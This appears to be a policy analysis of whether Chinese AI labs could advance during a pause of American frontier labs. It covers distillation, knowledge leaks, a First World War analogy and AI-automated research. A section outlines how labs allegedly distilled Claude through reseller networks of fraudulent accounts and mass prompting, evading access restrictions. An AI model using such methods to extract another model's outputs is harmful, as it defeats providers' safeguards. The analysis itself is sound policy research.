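An elasticity near zero therefore seems too pessimistic for China, since many useful methods need only modest experiments and careful researchers can learn more from each large one. An elasticity of 2.58 seems too high, because some of the most valuable ideas need large tests and the estimate probably attributes to cheaper chips some purchases that labs would have made anyway. A range of 0.5 to 1.5 seems more plausible, though it is a judgement. If researchers and compute are weighted equally, that range implies that the Chinese lab with twice as many researchers would have 0.50 to 0.88 times its rival's research effort. China's actual advantage in researcher numbers is about 1.2 to one, which lowers the result to roughly 0.46 to 0.63, so most of the compute gap would remain unless Chinese researchers were also better at choosing what to test.

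## Can Chinese labs advance with no frontier to follow?

Chinese labs could probably keep advancing beyond the paused frontier, but more slowly than they do now. Some of their recent progress came from American labs, which proved that certain goals were reachable and supplied methods, hints and training data. Nobody has measured how much of the progress came this way, so China's success at keeping up is weak evidence of how fast it could advance alone.

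### What a follower gets from a leader

Sometimes the most useful thing a follower learns is that a goal is reachable. OpenAI's o1, for example, showed other labs that it was worth using many of their chips to train models to reason. Without that proof, a lab might have given up after its first failures.

Products give more detailed hints. The AI Futures Project points out that engineers can learn a lot about a rival's model by talking to it or reading its model card, the document in which a developer describes a new model. Companies also hire their competitors' top researchers and question them about technical secrets.

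A pause would stop most new help of this kind, but China would keep what it already had.

| Help from American labs | During the catch-up phase | During the solo phase |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that a goal is reachable | Still there, because the paused models exist | None for anything more capable |
| Published methods | All still usable | Still usable, but few new ones from frontier labs |
| Model outputs to train on | Available while the companies keep selling access | Of little use once China's models are as good |
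| Hints from products | Still there | None about better models |
| Ideas carried by people who change jobs | More durable than usual, because the frontier isn't moving | Mostly used up, apart from plans for models that the labs never built |

### How distillation works

Distillation is the most direct of these routes. Labs routinely use it on their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how Chinese labs allegedly use it on Claude, Anthropic's model. The process has roughly five steps:

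1. The lab gets access. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so labs go through resellers with networks of false accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the lab's requests with those of other customers.
2. It sends tens of thousands of similar prompts about one valuable skill, such as coding or using software tools.
3. It collects the answers. DeepSeek allegedly also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers against a list of criteria.
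4. It throws out bad answers, for example code that fails its tests.
5. It trains its own model to produce the answers that are left.

In the last step, the model reads a prompt and predicts the stronger model's answer one token at a time. Training reduces this number:

loss = −ln p(token 1) − ln p(token 2) − … − ln p(last token)

Here p is the probability that the weaker model gave to the token the stronger model wrote. A token with a probability of 10% adds 2.3 to the loss, and one with 50% adds 0.7. After enough examples, the weaker model writes much like the stronger one.

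A model trained to copy another model's answers rarely gets much better than that model. But Anthropic says labs also use Claude to generate tasks for reinforcement learning, and a model that practises on those tasks can find solutions Claude never wrote. These distilled tasks would therefore stay useful early in the solo phase, until they became too easy.

### The 2026 allegations

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were harvesting its models' outputs, according to Just Security.

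The alleged volumes then became much larger. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* gives the figures from Anthropic's September report. The figures cover different periods, so the last column shows daily averages.

| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
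| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Anthropic had given a much lower figure for Alibaba in June. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* that a letter to US senators alleged nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. Either Alibaba's use jumped in July, or Anthropic had missed most of it and the figures for other companies may also be too low.

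Others made similar accusations in September. EconoTimes reports that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency named six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu) and said Chinese firms had also targeted models from OpenAI, Google and xAI since at least late 2024. Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

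The companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax hadn't responded publicly when TechInformed covered the February allegations, and Alibaba hadn't answered a June request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

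Outsiders can't check Anthropic's logs, and the company competes with the labs it accuses, but its evidence is fairly specific. Anthropic says that account data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and that the timing of MiniMax's requests fitted MiniMax's public product plans. It also says that when it released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If that is accurate, MiniMax valued the newest model's outputs much more than its predecessor's, and it would have no newer model to switch to during a pause.

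### How much capability distillation explains

There is no public estimate of how much of Chinese models' capability comes from distillation. Anthropic says that Chinese advances depend on it "in significant part" but gives no number. The two scenarios in Anthropic's paper on 2028 don't isolate its effect either, because they change China's access to chips and to American models together.

If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens (a guess), the total would be about 300 billion tokens. Moonshot pretrained K2 on 15.5 trillion, about 50 times as many. Distillation on this scale couldn't replace pretraining, but it could supply a large part of the much smaller set of examples that labs use afterwards to teach a model to reason, code and use tools. Those skills account for much of the difference between a mediocre model and a frontier one.

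Stan (2026) reports in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress. ByteDance isn't on the US agencies' list. If the ban held, its record is better evidence than Alibaba's or Moonshot's of what a Chinese lab can do without distillation. But ByteDance is also richer than the startups, so even if its models were as good as theirs, that wouldn't show that distillation had helped them little.

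New safeguards against distillation may provide a better test of how much Chinese labs depend on it. EconoTimes reports that, according to Anthropic's early results, the safeguards cut the data distillers obtained by 90% to 99%. If Chinese labs depended heavily on that data, the models they release in 2027 should fall further behind. The result will be hard to interpret, though, because American progress has sped up and chip rules have tightened at about the same time.

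### Do secrets leak, or do labs find the same things?

Distillation is only one of the ways labs learn from each other. The AI Futures Project argues that labs in both countries constantly take each other's "leaky" algorithmic secrets, which is why the big companies stay within about a year of one another. Security could slow the leaks, but it would also make research slower and less pleasant. Abiri (2025) similarly argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that AI capabilities spread too fast for any country to keep a lead, and cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from 9% to 2% in 13 months.

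Labs could also stay close because they make the same discoveries independently. They start from the same published research and have similar goals, so several may reach an idea within months of each other. While everyone is advancing, outsiders can't tell leaks from independent discovery. During a pause, though, a lab that relies on leaks would slow down, while one that finds most things for itself would continue at nearly its old speed.

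China's steady lag fits the leak explanation fairly well. A follower that falls further behind has more to copy and speeds up. As it gets closer, it has less to copy and slows down, so it tends to settle at a constant distance. A simple model of this is:

China's speed = own speed + k × lag

Own speed is how fast China would advance without American help, and k measures how quickly it absorbs what American labs have already done. Suppose China had been trailing by a steady six months. In the table, a month of progress is what American labs achieved in one month before the pause. Because the gap was steady, both countries had been making 12 months of progress a year.

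| China's own speed (months of progress a year) | k | Time to reach the paused frontier | Speed afterwards, compared with before | Progress beyond the frontier two years into the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 6 months | 100% | 18 months |
| 9 | 0.5 | 7 months | 75% | 13 months |
| 6 | 1 | 8 months | 50% | 8 months |
| 3 | 1.5 | 11 months | 25% | 3 months |

Before the pause, all four rows look identical, with China six months behind and moving as fast as the United States. No measurement of the lag can tell them apart. The catch-up phase wouldn't distinguish them well either, because it takes seven or eight months in both of the middle rows. (Stolen model weights could shorten it in any row without changing the speed afterwards.)

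Paused American labs could also learn from Chinese labs' discoveries, because Chinese labs publish a lot. If the American labs restarted, they could use those discoveries to begin much closer to the Chinese labs' level than their old models would be.

### The case that Chinese labs can lead

Chinese labs were the first to develop some important methods, including DeepSeek's compressed attention and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. Other labs adopted these methods, which suggests that Chinese researchers can do more than imitate.

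Researchers elsewhere also build on Chinese models. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese and American researchers engage with China's open models at broadly similar rates, and researchers at American companies use them too. This is weaker evidence of originality, since people may choose a model because it is free and easy to modify. But outside use could help a holdout, because outsiders would keep improving its open models. In Jin and colleagues' tests, the best modified versions repeatedly matched or beat the official releases. The gains were largest for small models, so outsiders would probably add little at the frontier.

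Some Chinese lab leaders want to stop following American labs. In a 2024 interview with 36Kr, DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said that the real gap between Chinese and American AI was the difference between originality and imitation, and that China couldn't follow forever. DeepSeek's later work on attention suggests that he was serious about doing original research.

### The case that they can't yet

Most of these inventions make a known kind of model cheaper to train or run. As far as outsiders can tell, Chinese labs haven't yet found a new way to make models more capable, as OpenAI did with o1. At the Beijing conference in January 2026, Tencent's Yao Shunyu said that Chinese teams quickly reproduce whatever others have proved possible, but that too few people there want to take big risks on new approaches.

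Business pressure discourages such risks. Lin Junyang said delivery demands already took up most of the Qwen team's resources, and publicly listed startups need to show results soon. These pressures make it hard to defend a project that might produce nothing for two years.

A shortage of compute has a similar effect. Suppose each bold idea has a 5% chance of working and needs one large test. A lab with enough compute for five tests a year has a 23% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁵), while a lab with enough for 35 has an 83% chance. If the smaller lab instead tests five ideas that a rival has shown to be promising, each with a 50% chance of working, it can expect two or three successes.

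Imitation is a sensible choice for a lab that is short of chips, so a history of imitation doesn't prove a lack of ability. But in the solo phase, no other lab would supply ideas already shown to work.

### Scientists cut off after 1914

The First World War provides one good measurement of what researchers lose when new ideas stop arriving from abroad. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) studies how the war split science into two camps, Germany and its allies against Britain, France and later the United States. A German chemistry journal that used to reach Harvard's library in 26 days took about 500 days in 1917. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies until 1926. The share of citations that went to recent work from the other camp fell by about 85%.

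The economists followed 8,734 scientists who had university posts by 1914, using their publications from 1905 to 1930. They compared fields that had relied on the other camp's best research with fields that had relied on research from home. Before the war, 32% of American biochemists' citations to frontier research went to the other camp, mostly to Germany, compared with 6% for American biologists. In simplified form, they estimated:

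change in output after 1914 = β × prewar reliance on the other camp + changes that affected everyone

American biochemists published 33% fewer papers a year after 1914 than a comparison with biologists would predict, with a wide range of error from about 9% to 57%. The estimated fall was 55% for Italian physicists, who had relied unusually heavily on research from the other camp. Losing access to the top 1% of research did about twice as much damage as losing access to the top 3%.

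The most important work suffered more. For scientists in fields like American biochemistry, the chance of writing a paper that led to a Nobel nomination fell almost to zero, though this result is imprecise because it rests on only 234 nominees. The affected scientists' output hadn't recovered in relative terms by 1930.

The results held when Iaria and colleagues tested for other ways the war might have disrupted these fields, by controlling for war deaths, leaving out chemists (many of whom worked on weapons), and looking only at the United States, where there was no fighting.

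A pause would differ from the situation after 1914 in ways that mostly favour the holdout. Scientists then missed discoveries their foreign colleagues were still making, but a holdout could read everything published, including new work from foreign universities and from companies the pause didn't cover. It would run out of things to copy only when it reached the paused frontier, so the loss would come gradually. American biochemistry was also a young field in 1914, whereas China has more elite AI researchers than any other country.

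If Chinese labs depend heavily on distillation, however, losing a stronger model to learn from could hurt them more than losing journals and conferences hurt the scientists. Distillation lets a lab train directly on a rival's work, which the scientists could never do.

### What past speed predicts

China's past speed is a fair guide to the catch-up phase, when it could still draw on most of the same help, but it is probably too optimistic for the solo phase. The two middle rows of the table seem the most plausible, given the biochemists' loss of about a third and the original work that Chinese labs have already done. In those rows, China would advance at half to three-quarters of its earlier speed. After two years it would be about 8 to 13 months of progress beyond the paused frontier, instead of the 18 months expected at its past speed.

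Chinese labs would probably progress unevenly. They could keep making models cheaper, training larger ones and adding more tasks for reinforcement learning, all of which they already do well. But if the next big gain needed a new kind of idea, they might stall for a long time before finding it.

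## Do AI systems that do research replace scarce researchers?

AI systems can replace a growing share of research labour, but they run on chips, so a lab that uses them to make up for a shortage of researchers needs more compute. In late 2026, people still directed most of the research even at Anthropic, one of the most automated labs. China's researchers would still matter a great deal if a pause began at that level of automation, but chips and access to the best models would matter far more if it began once AI could do nearly all research.

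### How compute buys labour

Once an AI system can do everything a researcher does, a lab's research labour is its staff plus the number of AI copies it can run. Whitfill and Wu write this as:

L = H + A × K ÷ c

H is the number of human researchers, and K is the compute the lab uses to run its models. One AI researcher needs c units of compute at first, and A measures how much the lab's methods have improved since then. If A doubles, the same chips run twice as many AI researchers.

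Suppose an American lab has 1,000 researchers and 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese lab. The table shows each lab's total labour as AI systems that do research need less compute to run. All the numbers are invented except the compute ratio.

| AI copies at the American lab | American lab | Chinese lab with 1,000 people | Chinese lab with 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,100 | 1,029 | 2,029 |
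| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,286 | 2,286 |
| 100,000 | 101,000 | 29,571 | 30,571 |

In the first row, the Chinese lab has twice the American lab's staff and nearly twice its labour. In the last row, the Chinese lab's extra 1,000 people add only 3% to its labour, and the American lab has more than three times as much labour because it has more compute.

Running AI systems that do research also takes chips away from experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote an OpenAI statement from July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, which means the share was at most 1% at the start. A lab already short of chips for experiments has less room to make the same change.

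### How much research AI did by late 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its own research and development its model Claude does. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the estimate as a way for the public to follow progress inside AI companies. The estimate uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt and people only supervise.

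IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had automated it.

By August, Claude led about 26% of the measured work, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90%, but did none fully autonomously.

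Outsiders can't check these ratings, because Anthropic published only the totals and its own models did the rating. The weighting may also lower the figure. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Anthropic weighted each category by the staff time spent on it. A task that AI has almost completely taken over uses little staff time, so it would get little weight.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, looked at the effect on Anthropic's progress instead. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025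 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If AI accounts for that share of the extra speed, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) says that different ways of analysing the tests give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have sped up less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

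The 80% figure is the most important for China and also the most disputed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. Counting that extra compute separately reduces AI's share to less than half. METR was confident that growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli's argument is about research compute. Because the argument starts from Anthropic's incentives, figures for what the company actually spent would strengthen it.

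Tadepalli illustrates the argument with a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If a lab doubles both its research labour and its compute, its progress doubles. With fixed compute, it would need about 3.5 times the labour to get the same result. A Chinese lab whose AI systems did research as well as Anthropic's, but which couldn't also expand its experiments, would therefore speed up less than Anthropic did.

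Making staff faster doesn't speed up research by the same factor. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that staff would have to work about five times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Surveys that report large gains in personal productivity are therefore weak evidence, on their own, of how fast models improve.

### What a shortage of compute would cost

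Parrack argues that as AI improves, a compute advantage increasingly becomes an advantage in speed and manpower. With nine times the compute and equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers, enough for several AI defenders against each Chinese AI attacker.

This manpower argument is mostly about the economy and the military. During a pause, American companies could still use their existing models in both areas, but could not use them to build more capable models. The American AI workforce would then make the United States safer without slowing China's research.

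The argument also assumes that both countries' models are about equally good. If China went well beyond the paused frontier, it would have fewer but more capable AI workers than the US. *Efficiency vs Capability* warns against assuming that numbers can make up for quality, since no number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. So the American advantage in numbers would probably matter less the longer the solo phase lasted.

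It is useful to compare China's research speed with that of an American lab just before the pause. If a Chinese lab has the same number of people but 1/3.5 of the research compute, Greenblatt's formula gives it 0.57 of the American lab's progress when people do all the research. If AI does all the research, the Chinese lab also has 1/3.5 of the labour, and the figure falls to 0.29. Parrack's estimate allows for diminishing returns to running more research in parallel, which would raise the two figures to roughly 0.75 and 0.53. Under both estimates, the same chip shortage slows research more when AI does the work.

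A holdout could recover some of this without more chips. *Efficiency vs Capability* gives a central estimate that better methods multiply the AI labour from a given amount of compute by about 2.5 each year. At that rate, a lab with 1/3.5 of its American rival's compute would need about 16 months to run as many AI researchers as the rival could on the day it paused. The paper's range of estimates implies between about seven months and three years. These times could be too short, because the historical rate came from labs that were hiring quickly, and efficiency might improve more slowly at a lab that couldn't grow.

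### Where a holdout could get AI researchers

China could start with its own models, which trail the American frontier by about three to eight months. That is a large gap when automation is advancing this quickly. If Chinese models in December 2026 were as good as Anthropic's were between April and September of that year, they could lead from a few percent to a little over a quarter of a lab's research, assuming the lab had equally good tools for using them. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so a lab with few elite researchers could run a rival's model instead of building its own.

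American models might be even more useful during a pause. A Chinese lab that buys access to one gets research labour that runs on American chips, which eases its shortages of both researchers and compute. Besides distilling the model for training data, the lab could use it directly to write code, check experiments and look for bugs. Some Chinese labs allegedly already get such access through resellers. A government that wanted to slow a holdout would therefore have to restrict Chinese labs' use of American models for research as well as for distillation.

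Stolen weights would be harder to cut off, but the holdout would have to run them on its own chips. The stolen models might also be better than any on sale. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who observed that the recent acceleration shows up only when unreleased internal models are included. If so, a holdout limited to public models would have weaker AI systems for research than the paused labs had.

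All of these models would help most with work that many engineers already know how to do and that a test can check. They could fill many of the ordinary jobs in a frontier lab. They would be less help to a lab that didn't know which research direction to take.

### What happens while some tasks still need people

Whitfill and Wu's equation assumes that AI can do everything a researcher does. *Efficiency vs Capability* models the more likely case, in which AI can do only some research tasks and all the tasks are needed. If AI can do a share α of them, research capacity is:

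R = [α^(1/σ) × X^ρ + (1 − α)^(1/σ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

L now counts only human researchers, and X is AI labour, measured as the number of people needed to do the same work. The elasticity σ measures how easily extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. The paper uses 0.61, which means extra work can't make up for a shortfall very easily.

When AI can do more than X ÷ (L + X) of the tasks, the formula becomes R = L + X. The lab then has to spread its AI labour so thinly across the automated tasks that it moves some people back to them.

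The table applies this to an American lab and a Chinese lab with equal numbers of staff. It assumes that AI labour is equivalent to seven times the staff at the American lab and twice the staff at the Chinese one. These numbers are invented, with a ratio of 3.5 to one. A capacity of 1 is what the staff could do without AI.

| Share of tasks AI can do | American lab's capacity | Chinese lab's capacity | Chinese gain from 10% more people | Chinese gain from 10% more AI labour |
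|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 10% | None |
| 25% | 1.9 | 1.8 | 9% | 1% |
| 50% | 4.0 | 2.7 | 6% | 4% |
| 90% | 8.0 | 3.0 | 3% | 7% |

When AI can do a quarter of the tasks, the American lab's extra AI labour hardly helps, because both labs must wait for people to do the rest. Even unlimited AI labour would raise capacity to only about 2.1. When AI can do half the tasks, that limit rises to about 5.9, and the American lab's advantage in AI labour begins to matter. At 90% of tasks, the Chinese lab gains twice as much from AI labour as from people.

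Human judgement therefore becomes more valuable at first, then less valuable as automation continues. At 50% automation, one more researcher adds about 1.7 times as much to the Chinese lab as before AI, and about three times as much to the American lab, which has more AI labour to direct. By 90%, an extra researcher adds only as much as they would have without AI. Midway through automation, a good researcher has even more reason to prefer the lab with more chips.

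These numbers leave out experiments, so they understate how much having less compute would hurt the Chinese lab. The 0.61 comes from models of economic growth, because nobody has measured it for AI research. If the true value is lower, a shortage of researchers would limit progress even more.

Partial automation can also produce a burst of progress that runs out. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary parts that use equal amounts of compute, where AI is good at improving only one. If AI makes that part ten times as efficient, the whole system becomes only about 1.8 times as efficient. The other part then uses almost all the compute, so improving the first part further helps little. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and less with designing new architectures.

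A holdout would benefit most if AI progress became self-sustaining, meaning it kept accelerating without more people or chips. A small stock of chips would then delay the holdout's progress more than cap it. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that self-sustaining progress would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, and they think the figure has been rising.

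*Efficiency vs Capability* finds self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of its simulations, though it warns that this isn't a probability. In 80% of them, the slower factor is how efficiently AI does the tasks it can already do, not how many tasks it can do. That might suit Chinese labs, which have been especially good at efficiency, but the acceleration needs both kinds of progress.

### The skills AI replaces least

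Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineering includes writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. AI now does much of the coding, but it seems weakest at diagnosing complicated faults, checking results and deciding what is worth trying.

Debugging is the clearest case where AI systems don't replace researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimization problem, but rarely solve complex debugging problems. In an optimization problem, a model has a score to improve, whereas someone debugging a training run may not know what is wrong or how to tell when they have fixed it.

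China has people who can do this, as DeepSeek's work on V4's unstable training showed. American labs probably have more of them, but Chinese labs don't appear to be short of them.

AI systems produce so much work that checking it is a problem. The Decoder reports that human code review had become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. Some reviews need a top specialist, but many need only a competent engineer with enough time. China trains a great many such engineers, and a lab with fewer AI researchers also has less output to review.

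Evidence on judgement is more mixed. Anthropic tested Claude at difficult points in real research sessions by comparing its choice of next step with a human researcher's. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives Claude's score as 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The article describes this both as matching the human's judgement and as picking a better step. These are very different achievements, because a model that always agreed with a researcher would be no better than the researcher.

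Still, the score rose by 13 points in five months, so people may not keep their advantage for long. Choosing the next step in a session is also a much smaller decision than choosing which approach a lab should spend half a year on, and the test doesn't measure how well Claude makes the larger decision. According to Cunningham and colleagues, one study found that reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with people's, while another found weaknesses in both taste and execution.

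Broader tests also suggest that the best models still need people. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the organization tried six models on its own staff's tasks in November 2026, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard it expects of employees. Running a research organization differs from building a frontier model, but both involve vague assignments and results that take expertise to judge.

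Judgement about research directions is the skill China is most likely to be short of, although the evidence is thin. Tencent's Yao Shunyu has complained about a lack of risk-taking, which supports this view. Moonshot's choice of fewer attention heads is evidence against it, though that choice only improved a known design. AI would relieve a shortage of engineers much sooner than a shortage of people with good research judgement. But a lab needs only a few such people, and it needs fewer if it has fewer AI systems doing research for them to direct.

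### How the starting level changes the answer

If a pause had begun in December 2026, AI would have sped up China's research without replacing most of its researchers. The two labs in the table have almost the same capacity when AI can do a quarter of the tasks, so the compute gap would matter mainly because of its effect on experiments. China has plenty of people to do the remaining work, and its own models could already do much of what American models could. Losing access to American models would hurt China's research, but less than losing it later would.

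China would be in a harder position if the pause began when AI could do about half of research tasks, because it would need good judgement more than before and would have noticeably less AI labour than the American labs had when they stopped. A few outstanding researchers returning to China could matter more at this stage than at any other, since each could direct a large amount of AI work.

If AI could do nearly all research tasks, the number of researchers in China would hardly matter. China's speed would depend on how many AI systems its chips could run and how good those systems were at research. Stealing one model could then give it a complete research workforce immediately, so protecting model weights would matter more than keeping researchers from moving to China. If China couldn't steal or access such a model, it would have to use weaker ones to reach a much more advanced paused frontier.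 It would still have most of a follower's advantages, and its AI systems would get better at research as it caught up.

Labs could move between these levels quickly. Mowshowitz cites an extrapolation by the researcher Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027 and plausibly comes close to full automation by the end of that year. The extrapolation is based on very few measurements. *Efficiency vs Capability* makes a similar prediction from the length of tasks AI can complete, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. It estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that previously only people could do.

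Applied to the six months from February to August 2026, that rule would have taken the automated share from about 1% to more than 70%. Anthropic's estimate for August was 26%. The figures aren't exactly comparable, because a model may be able to do a task before a company trusts it to lead the work. But the gap suggests that as models complete longer tasks on tests, research becomes automated more slowly than the rule implies. Still, a rise from less than 1% to 26% in six months is fast enough that delaying a pause by a year could change which shortage mattered most to China.
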